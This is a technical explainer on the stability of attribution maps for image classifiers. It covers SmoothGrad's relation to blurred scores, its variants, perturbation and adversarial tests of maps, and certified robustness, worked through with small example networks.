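Smilkov and colleagues compared several settings by eye and found that a noise level of 10 to 20% of the pixel range best balanced a sharp map against one that kept the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied from image to image. On a scale of 256 grey levels, that is a standard deviation of about 26 to 51 levels, which is visible as heavy grain. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, from 2025, still used 10% noise and 50 copies for its main maps.

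The 2017 evidence was also visual, because Smilkov and colleagues considered measuring map quality an unsolved problem. They checked whether the bright pixels lay on the object. They also took photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, made a map for each class, scaled both maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the two objects better than the other methods. It helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, and they could not explain why. They acknowledged that the maps might improve for some reason other than steadier derivatives, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

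### The gradient of a blurred score

As the number of copies grows, the SmoothGrad map approaches an expected value. To see what that is, define a blurred class score, the average score over all noisy copies:

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(x + z)\right]$$

Changing a pixel of $x$ changes the same pixel in every copy by the same amount. The derivative of the average score is therefore the average of the derivatives:

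$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S(x + z)\right]$$

SmoothGrad thus estimates the raw gradient map of a different function, the blurred score. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this identity for arbitrary networks in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. It also holds for ReLU networks, because a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. The blurring averages the scores of many slightly different images, without mixing neighbouring pixels within any one image.

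In the single-layer ReLU model of the previous section, with weights $w = (3, -4)$, the raw map jumped by 5 when a change of 0.0004 in the image moved $w \cdot x$ from 0.001 to −0.001. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to each pixel gives $w \cdot x$ a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected SmoothGrad map is $w$ multiplied by the probability that the ReLU is active. Over the same change in the image, this probability falls only from 0.5008 to 0.4992, so the expected map changes by 0.008.

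A general limit follows if the score is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two images. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove it with Stein's lemma, which expresses the average gradient through scores alone:

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\left[z \, S(x + z)\right]$$

A pixel gets a high value if the copies in which it happens to be brighter tend to have higher scores. Now compare the maps of two images $x$ and $x'$, using the same noise for both. In any direction $u$ of length 1, the difference between the maps is

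$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot z)\left(S(x + z) - S(x' + z)\right)\right]$$

The factor $u \cdot z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the difference in scores is never more than $L \|x - x'\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the whole expression is at most $\sigma \cdot L \|x - x'\| / \sigma^2$, so

$$\|\nabla S_\sigma(x) - \nabla S_\sigma(x')\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma} \, \|x - x'\|$$

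*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit half as large, $L/(2\sigma)$. This is too small, because for the one-pixel score $L|x|$, the expected SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of $0.80\,L/\sigma$ around $x = 0$. The paper still correctly concludes that the expected map is more stable when the noise is stronger or the gradients are smaller, whatever the number of pixels.

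This limit depends on $L$, which is hard to compute for a deep network. Wang and colleagues give a second limit that doesn't use $L$. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the map changes at a rate of at most $2F/\sigma^2$. For a class probability, $F$ is 1, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a limit of 200, however steep the classifier is.

Both limits grow as the noise shrinks. Myana and colleagues use the blurred score to extend a stability theorem to ReLU networks, and note that it converges to the original score as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The theorem therefore applies to a function arbitrarily close to the network, but its guarantee may weaken as that function gets closer.

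### What averaging does to the two small classifiers

The classifier $f_2$ outputs the larger of two pair averages. At the image (0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49), the left pair leads by 0.01. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise in this lead also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The left pair still leads in 54% of the noisy copies, where the raw map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). In the other 46%, the raw map is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The expected average is about (0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23).

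Adding 0.02 to the last two pixels reverses the percentages, and the averaged map becomes (0.23, 0.23, 0.27, 0.27). The raw map moves a distance of 1.0, while the averaged map moves 0.08, within the limit of 0.2 that $L/\sigma$ allows. But the averaged map of the original image lies 0.46 away from its raw map.

For $f_1 = x_1 + x_3$, the raw map is (1, 0, 1, 0) for every noisy copy, so the average is also (1, 0, 1, 0), with a total variation of 3 at any noise level. Averaging over inputs removes roughness only where it varies from one nearby image to another, so SmoothGrad isn't equivalent to blurring the finished map.

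### How many copies are enough

These results concern the expected map, and a real map contains sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a number of copies proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

brings the map of an image with $d$ pixel values within $\varepsilon$ of the expected one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error thus falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) points out that the maximal gradient norm in this result depends on the network's weights, so no single $n$ suits every classifier. In experiments on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies than their theorem requires, and fewer still with weaker noise.

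Fifty copies may be plenty for displaying a map but too few for comparisons. In $f_2$, the left pair should score slightly higher, but with 50 copies the right pair scores higher in about a quarter of runs, because too many copies happen to favour it. With 1,000 copies this happens in fewer than one run in a hundred. Two 50-copy maps of the same image typically differ by about 0.1, while the expected map changes by only 0.08 when the image changes. Measuring input stability on SmoothGrad maps therefore requires separating random variation between runs from the effect of changing the image, for example by using the same noise for both images.

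### Absolute values inside the average

The identity depends on averaging signed derivatives. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad as an average of absolute derivatives, and show that this version is not the gradient of any blurred score. Smilkov and colleagues use signed derivatives in their formula, and discuss taking absolute values as a way to display the finished map.

Whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging matters most where the derivatives are pure noise. Suppose the derivative for a background pixel varies from copy to copy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The signed average over 50 copies will typically be around 0.014 in magnitude and will keep shrinking as $n$ grows, while the average of the absolute values settles at about 0.08. Every such background pixel gets about the same value, so the map looks smooth, but the noise remains as a uniform glow instead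 of scatter.

Averaging absolute values still makes a map more stable, although the map can no longer be interpreted as a derivative. The noise clouds around two similar images overlap almost completely, so the average of any bounded quantity over one cloud is close to its average over the other. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses the same kind of overlap, with noise spread evenly over a ball, to guarantee a minimum similarity between maps.

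### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and averaged the result. Odd terms cancel, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. Written compactly, what remains is

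$$\hat{M} \approx M + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \Delta M + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} \Delta^2 M + \dots$$

where $\Delta M$ adds up the second derivatives of the map with respect to all pixels. Seo and colleagues saw the raw map plus a series of higher derivatives, found no term that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that there is none.

No single term smooths, but the series as a whole is the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur. Take a one-pixel map that fluctuates as $\sin(30x)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$. Each application of $\Delta$ multiplies it by −900, so the series becomes

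$$\sin(30x)\left(1 - 4.5 + 10.125 - \dots\right) = e^{-4.5} \sin(30x)$$

Averaging shrinks the fluctuation to about 1% of its original size. The first two terms alone would give −3.5 times the original, and the first three would give 6.6 times, so interpreting the terms one by one is misleading.

The series also requires the score to have many continuous derivatives throughout a region containing all the noisy copies. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and appeal to theorems showing that networks can approximate smooth functions. For $f_2$, the raw map is constant on either side of the kink, so all its derivatives at the image are zero and the series gives the raw map, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), instead of the correct average, (0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23). Averaging changes the maps of ReLU networks because some noisy copies fall across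 a kink, and a Taylor series at one image contains no information about a kink some distance away.

The analysis shows that a SmoothGrad map depends on more than the gradient at the image. This also follows from the account of SmoothGrad as blurring.

### Squares, variances and noise in the weights

Some variants keep the noisy copies but combine the maps differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives. VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives across the copies, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. NoiseGrad applies noise to the network's weights instead of the image, for example by multiplying each weight by a random number close to 1, and then averages the resulting maps.

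The table gives their expected values for the two small classifiers, with $\sigma = 0.1$ for image noise and a standard deviation of 20% for weight noise.

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ at (0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23) |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.135, 0.135, 0.115, 0.115) |
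| VarGrad | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.062, 0.062, 0.062, 0.062) |
| NoiseGrad | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.29, 0.29, 0.25, 0.25) |

VarGrad gives zero to every pixel of $f_1$, including the two that determine its output. Adding a linear function to any score changes the gradient by the same amount in every copy, so the variance does not change. In this sense Seo and colleagues are right that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. It highlights pixels whose effect on the score depends on the rest of the image, or, as Sarpong and Commey put it, features for which the gradient is locally unstable. Seo and colleagues found VarGrad maps of photographs less noisy than raw ones and comparable to those of other recent methods. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Smilkov and colleagues that the fluctuations in a gradient are meaningless, since a map of their size should then be meaningless too. Either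 the fluctuations carry information about the object, or a map can look good without being informative.

SmoothGrad-Squared adds the variance to the square of the SmoothGrad map, so both steady and varying effects raise a pixel's score. Like averaging absolute values, it stops opposite signs from cancelling. NoiseGrad's map instead describes an average over many networks close to the trained one. For $f_2$ the result is much like SmoothGrad's, because noise in either the weights or the image can change which pair wins.

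### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Blurring can also happen inside the network. Wang and colleagues report that Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) replaced ReLU with softplus and proved that the resulting maps are more robust. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that, for a network with one hidden layer and a suitable sharpness $\beta$, the raw map of the softplus network closely approximates the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network.

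The reason is visible in a single unit, where noise in the image gives the input $w \cdot x$ a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|$. Averaged over this noise, the slope of the ReLU rises from 0 to 1 along the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. The slope of softplus also rises from 0 to 1, but along the logistic curve. If $\beta = 1.6/(\sigma\|w\|)$, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. For $w = (3, -4)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this $\beta$ is about 3.2.

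The match is looser for a whole network. Units with longer weight vectors need a smaller $\beta$, while the usual replacement gives all units the same one. In deeper layers, the noise has also passed through other units. Softplus takes one backward pass instead of 50 and leaves no sampling error, but the map then belongs to the altered network. With a $\beta$ of 3.2, a unit that used to output 0 at the kink outputs 0.22. Such differences can add up over many layers, so it's worth checking that the predictions stay the same.

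### Stability across training sets

The limits so far concern small changes to the image. Ye and Farnia asked whether the same averaging also makes maps more stable when the classifier is trained on different data. They consider the distance between a classifier's map and the average map over all possible training sets. They define the stability error as the most that replacing one training example can change this distance, after averaging over the randomness of training.

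Their proof reuses Stein's lemma with the weights changing in place of the image. A raw map depends on the weights through derivatives, while an averaged map depends on them only through scores, and this caps its sensitivity to the weights at a value proportional to $1/\sigma$. The resulting bounds are related by

$$\text{bound for SmoothGrad} = \text{bound for the raw map} \times \left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+q)}$$

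$K$ depends on the size of the weights, and $q$ is the curvature of the training loss multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the training steps. The bound for the raw map shrinks as $1/(N-1)$ for $N$ training images and grows with the number of training steps.

Ye and Farnia summarise this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but that is accurate only if $q$ is close to zero. If $q = 1$, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29%, not by half. For deep networks, $q$ may be very large. With 50 layers, every weight matrix of norm 1 and images of length 1, their upper bound on the curvature is about 377,500. If the curvature were that high, doubling the noise would barely change the bound. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is lower. The theorem is a reason to expect more stable maps, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

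Their second result concerns fidelity, by which they mean closeness to the original unsmoothed map. For an image with $m$ pixel values, the expected distance between the smoothed and raw maps is at most

$$\Lambda \, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. This is an upper limit as well, so the actual distance need not grow in proportion to $\sigma$. For $f_1$ it is zero at every noise level. For $f_2$ it is 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.46 at 0.1 and 0.48 at 0.2, and it never exceeds 0.5. The proof excludes ReLU, whose kinks allow even very faint noise to produce a large distance.

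Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping parts of a dataset, using ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. As the noise increased, the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps consistently fell, and the distance from the raw maps consistently rose. The distance between the networks' maps could fall even if their patterns became no more similar, because averaging gradients that point in different directions shrinks them, and two maps with small values are close together even if their patterns have nothing in common. The distance formula doesn't rescale the maps to correct for this.

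The problem affects two other measures less. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 when two pictures are identical. Top-pixel overlap takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. Ye and Farnia computed both measures on 512 ImageNet test images, with 15% noise and 100 copies. The first six rows of the table compare two ResNet50 networks, each trained on its own 500,000 images. The other rows compare publicly available networks, including Swin and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. MoreauGrad is a variant of the raw gradient designed to be robust and sparse, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM.

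| Networks | Map | SSIM, unsmoothed | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training images | Raw gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| | MoreauGrad | 0.621 | 0.785 | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
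| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |
| Different training recipes | Raw gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin | Raw gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin and ConvNeXt | Raw gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing raised the overlap in every comparison. For raw gradients from networks trained on different images, the overlap doubled but was still low, at 0.122. At that level, the two networks share roughly 110 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 60 without smoothing and about 5 for pixels chosen at random. Nearly four out of five top pixels still depend on which half of the data the network was trained on.

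The SSIM results are less uniform, and for Grad-CAM they are hard to interpret. Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM values to its concentrated, block-like patterns. They display the maps as colours laid over the photograph, and their settings suggest that they computed SSIM on these overlays. If so, some of the similarity comes from the photograph itself. Grad-CAM's overlap of 0.110 shows that a map can look almost the same after retraining while its highest scores move elsewhere.

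Ye and Farnia report that, by these measures, the stabilising effect peaks at a suitable $\sigma$, whereas the Euclidean distance keeps falling as $\sigma$ increases.

### Whether the raw map is the truth

Ye and Farnia call it natural to treat the unsmoothed map as the ground truth. In a further experiment with ten networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet, they describe the distance from the unsmoothed map as bias and the disagreement between networks as variance. They find that smoothing lowers variance but raises bias. Part of this trade-off comes from how they define bias, since the unsmoothed map automatically has none and any method that changes it must have some.

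A result by Agarwal and colleagues suggests a different standard. They considered a version of LIME, a method that explains a classifier by fitting a simple model to its outputs on altered copies of an input. Their version adds normal noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares. In expectation its weights are identical to the SmoothGrad map:

$$\text{score of pixel } i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\left(S(x + z), \, x_i + z_i\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

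SmoothGrad therefore gives the best linear approximation of the classifier across all the noisy copies of an image, while the raw map gives the best one for vanishingly small changes to that image.

For $f_2$, the two standards favor different maps. If the first two pixels brighten by 0.005, the score rises by 0.005. The raw map predicts this exactly, while the SmoothGrad map predicts a rise of only 0.0027. But over noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$, a linear prediction from the SmoothGrad map has a typical error of 0.030, compared with 0.055 for the raw map, even when each prediction uses its best constant. The distance of 0.46 between the maps is an error only if the goal is to describe the smaller changes.

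Ye and Farnia recommend choosing how much to smooth by purpose. Someone debugging a misclassified image needs to know about this particular network, including its quirks, and should smooth little. A researcher using a classifier to discover a pattern in the world, such as which part of the eye shows signs of anaemia, wants a result that doesn't depend on the training sample. Agreement between networks is necessary there but not sufficient, since two networks can rely on the same misleading background.

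Neither standard settles whether noise of 10 to 20% is too strong. When Smilkov and colleagues showed that derivatives fluctuate between images that look identical, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise they recommend for SmoothGrad is ten to twenty times stronger. The argument that the fluctuations are meaningless depends on the changes being invisible, but SmoothGrad averages over changes that are plainly visible. The noisy copies also differ from the clean photographs on which most classifiers train. If a network no longer recognises the dog in many of those copies, its blurred score may be a poor guide to how it recognised the dog in the original.

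## Perturbation tests: how far maps move when the image barely changes

The stability limits for SmoothGrad apply to an idealised average, and most depend on constants that nobody can compute for a deep network. Perturbation tests measure stability directly. A researcher changes an image slightly, checks that the classifier still predicts the same class, and compares the attribution maps of the two images. The result depends on how the researcher chooses the change and measures the difference between the maps.

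### Measuring the difference between two maps

Let $M$ be the map of an image $x$ and $M'$ the map of a changed copy $x'$. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(M) \cap T_k(M')|}{k}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. Ye and Farnia divide by the number of pixels in either set, which gives lower values. If two maps share 300 of their top 1,000 pixels, the overlap is 0.30 by the formula above and 0.18 by theirs.

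Rank correlation compares the order of all pixels. Spearman's version, for $n$ pixels without ties, is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps. It equals 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Kendall's version, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* uses, looks at pairs of pixels and counts how many keep their order. In both versions, thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can dominate the result.

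Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. In each window it equals

$$\frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2s_{MM'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(s_M^2 + s_{M'}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average scores, $s_M^2$ and $s_{M'}^2$ the variances, $s_{MM'}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero.

None of these measures takes into account how much the image changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed one that does, the local Lipschitz estimate:

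$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|M - M'\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, among images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Doubling all of a method's scores doubles its estimate, so the estimate can't fairly compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use relative changes to avoid this problem. Their relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the list of class scores, $h$:

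$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| (M - M') / M \right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(x')\|, \; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero in the denominator. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. Two related measures have the same numerator, but one divides it by the relative change in the pixels and the other by the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer. All three are very sensitive to pixels with scores near zero, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as a change of 9,900%.

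### How two measures can disagree

The classifier $f_2$ from the earlier sections outputs the larger of two pair averages. Adding 0.02 to each of the last two pixels of the image (0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49) is a change of length 0.028. The table compares three maps before and after this change, with expected values for SmoothGrad and random masking.

| Map | Distance moved | Distance divided by change in image | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation |
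|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.00 | 35 | 0 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Random masking | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

SmoothGrad is about 13 times as stable as the raw gradient by the Lipschitz ratio, but no more stable by top-2 overlap or rank correlation. The scores in the SmoothGrad map are so close together that their order reverses even though they hardly move.

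The disagreement matters most when someone looks at the map as a picture. Once the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, all three change by the same amount, with a ratio of 71. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses top-$k$ overlap because researchers nearly always display normalised maps, so the absolute scores mean little.

Stability measures can also give conflicting results on trained networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the SSIM of maps under random noise but worsened their relative output stability. This is probably because such training also makes the class scores change less, and relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in those scores.

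### Shifting every pixel by the same amount

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens to a map when the input changes but the network's computation doesn't. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift:

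$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

where $m$ is the shift. All activations are therefore identical in the two networks, and both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The raw gradient maps were identical too, as were those of two methods that modify the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet. Gradient times input failed the test because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by the shifted pixel values. For example, let $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with the image (0, 1). After the shift, the image is (−1, 0) and the classifier is $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. The output is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (0, 1) to (−2, 0).

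Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros and passed with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data. The darkest-value baseline isn't a general remedy, because when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to the inputs instead of a constant, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which implicitly uses zero as its reference, also failed.

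The failures occur because changing the pixel encoding changes which image a baseline of zeros represents. With values from 0 to 1, it is a black image, while with values from −1 to 0, it is a white one. One map accounts for how the output differs from the output for black, and the other for how it differs from the output for white, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A user who doesn't know how the software encodes pixels can't tell whether a map was computed against black or white.

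Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image doesn't remove the error from a shifted baseline. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad passed the test whenever the underlying method did and failed otherwise. Averaging reduces random fluctuations, but the baseline error is the same in every copy.

### Random noise

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used random noise as a baseline for deliberately chosen changes. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by a fixed amount. With a change of 8 grey levels, the maps for the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, whether the maps came from the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a refinement of layer-wise relevance propagation.

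Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise moved scores around within small areas but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, even when the top-$k$ overlap was only 30%. Top-$k$ overlap counts a dot that moves by one pixel as a complete loss, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far the centre of mass of the scores moved, and found that this measure agreed best with the change they perceived.

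In one example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a handwritten digit three times. The noise barely changed the probability of the predicted class, but the maps changed considerably, most of all those from occlusion and LIME.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger comparison of seven methods, with 50 slightly changed copies of each of 100 inputs. SmoothGrad was the most stable when they divided the change in the attribution by the change in hidden activations or class scores, beating the others by 12.7% on average. Their inputs were records of personal data, such as credit records, which have far fewer values than a photograph, so the result may not apply to pixel maps.

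### Worst-case changes

In their main experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby image that changed the map most, rather than adding random noise, because the local Lipschitz estimate is a maximum. They allowed up to 200 map computations per image, or 40 for the slower methods, and tested 100 handwritten digits and a few photographs. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the network gave that breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. The two images looked almost the same, but their raw gradient maps were very different.

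Small changes to the image altered the maps from every method tested. Methods that alter the input, especially LIME, tended to be less stable than gradient-based ones. These estimates of instability are lower bounds, since a search of 200 attempts can cover only a tiny part of the possible changes to 150,528 pixel values. Some of LIME's instability may also come from its random sampling, which can produce different maps for the same image.

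Ghorbani and colleagues searched more efficiently for image changes that would move the map, using information from the network to choose each step. They limited how much any pixel value could change and kept only images with the same predicted class. These changes moved the maps far more than random noise of the same size. In one photograph of a truck, the high scores moved to a cloud above it, though the network still recognised the truck. Of the three methods, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb.

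One explanation for the gap between random and worst-case changes is the number of pixels. In a single-layer model with $n$ equal weights, small changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If all the changes push in the same direction, the effect grows with $n$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, changes in the same direction have about 388 times the effect of random ones. Consistent with this, the maps of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

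This model explains large changes in a map's strength but not changes in its pattern, because a single-layer map is always a multiple of the weights. The high scores can move from a truck to a cloud only if the network has several units that respond to different pixels, as $f_2$ does.

### When the classifier itself has changed its computation

An unstable map does not prove that the attribution method is at fault. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that, in their own results, the raw gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both images, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. Likewise, for $f_2$, a method that gave the same map for both images would hide the switch from one pair to the other.

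Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map should change when the classifier's behaviour does. They trained a small network to separate points on two circles. When they moved some points slightly, the predicted class stayed the same, but the hidden activations looked like those of the other class. They therefore divide the change in a map by the change in hidden activations or class scores, so a large change in the map counts as instability only if those activations or scores changed little.

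Even these measures wrongly penalise the raw gradient map of $f_2$. Its hidden activations are the two pair averages, which go from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.50, 0.51), and its score rises by only 0.01. Both denominators are therefore small, and both measures indicate severe instability, although the map is correct before and after the change. The important change is which pair determines the output, and neither the activations nor the scores show this directly.

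Myana and colleagues divide the change in a map differently, for their own variant of Integrated Gradients. One part comes from the change in the network's output along the path from the baseline, and they say a faithful map should reflect it. The other part comes from changes in how the method distributes the output among the pixels. This second part can't simply count as error, because it also depends on the network's gradients and, as they acknowledge, carries information about which pixels matter.

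In the constant-shift test, every activation stays the same, so a change in the map must come from the method or its baseline. Adding noise changes the activations as well as the image. If a raw gradient map then changes, the cause is the classifier, because the method has no random component and no settings to choose. For LIME or RISE, some of the change may come from sampling, and running the method twice on the same image would show how much.

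Tests with random noise indicate how much maps might vary under ordinary conditions, such as camera noise. A worst-case search shows that an image with a misleading map exists nearby, but not how likely anyone is to encounter it by chance. One such image is enough, though, for someone who wants to deceive an auditor who relies on the maps.

Even if the classifier is the cause, instability limits what a user can do with a map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation meant to hold around an image should stay roughly constant there. The first raw gradient map of $f_2$ assigns zero to pixels 3 and 4, which implies that adding 0.02 to them will not change the score, but the score rises by 0.01. The map is accurate for changes of less than 0.01 to those pixels and inaccurate for larger ones.

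Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a map with the same score everywhere never changes. Sarpong and Commey describe a pair of measures by Yeh and colleagues that addresses this. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a given distance of the image. Infidelity tests whether the map predicts the effect of a random change $I$ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(I \cdot M - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

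According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging a map over nearby images lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. In experiments, both measures often improved. Larger changes $I$ to the image favour averaged maps.

### Proving that no bad change exists

A search that finds no harmful change may have missed one. Certification proves that no change up to a given size can alter a map in a specified way. Levine and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2019) certified the raw gradient map of ReLU networks by calculating a distance around the image within which the network stays linear, so the map stays identical. The guarantees from Levine and colleagues, and later ones for single pixels, apply to maps averaged over many noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, and hold for any network structure.

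Suppose that a pixel is among the top $K\%$ in a proportion $p$ of all possible noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the image moves by a distance $r$, how far can $p$ fall? The worst case follows in three steps:

1. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Copies that lie further in the direction of the move become more likely, and those on the opposite side become less likely. The proportion falls most if the pixel is in the top group only for the copies furthest back.
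2. Along the direction of the move, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The rear part that contains a proportion $p$ of the original cloud ends at a distance $a$ from its centre, where $\Phi(a/\sigma) = p$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Therefore $a = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.
3. After the move, the same boundary lies at $a - r$ from the new centre. The proportion is now at least

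$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The pixel is still in the top group for more than half of the copies as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If the test accepts only pixels with $p$ above a threshold $\tau$, this is true for every change up to the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Levine and colleagues prove the bound in the third step for any score between 0 and 1, and use it to guarantee top-$K$ overlap. The guarantee allows for twice the shift because one pixel's average may fall while another's rises. For example, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and changes of up to 0.03, a pixel that averages 0.80 on the original image can't fall behind one that averages less than 0.67 on that image.

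Such a gap between the pixels ranked $i$ and $2K - i$ guarantees that at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay there. If fewer than $i$ stayed, more than $K - i$ others would have to enter the top $K$. At least one of these would have started below rank $2K - i$ and overtaken one of the original top $i$ pixels, which the gap rules out.

This guarantee was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 copies, the margin for sampling error alone requires a gap of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the margin is manageable, but the gaps were still too small. Levine and colleagues therefore set the highest-scoring entries in each copy's map to one and the rest to zero before averaging. This version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for the top 20% of pixel values and changes of length up to 0.03.

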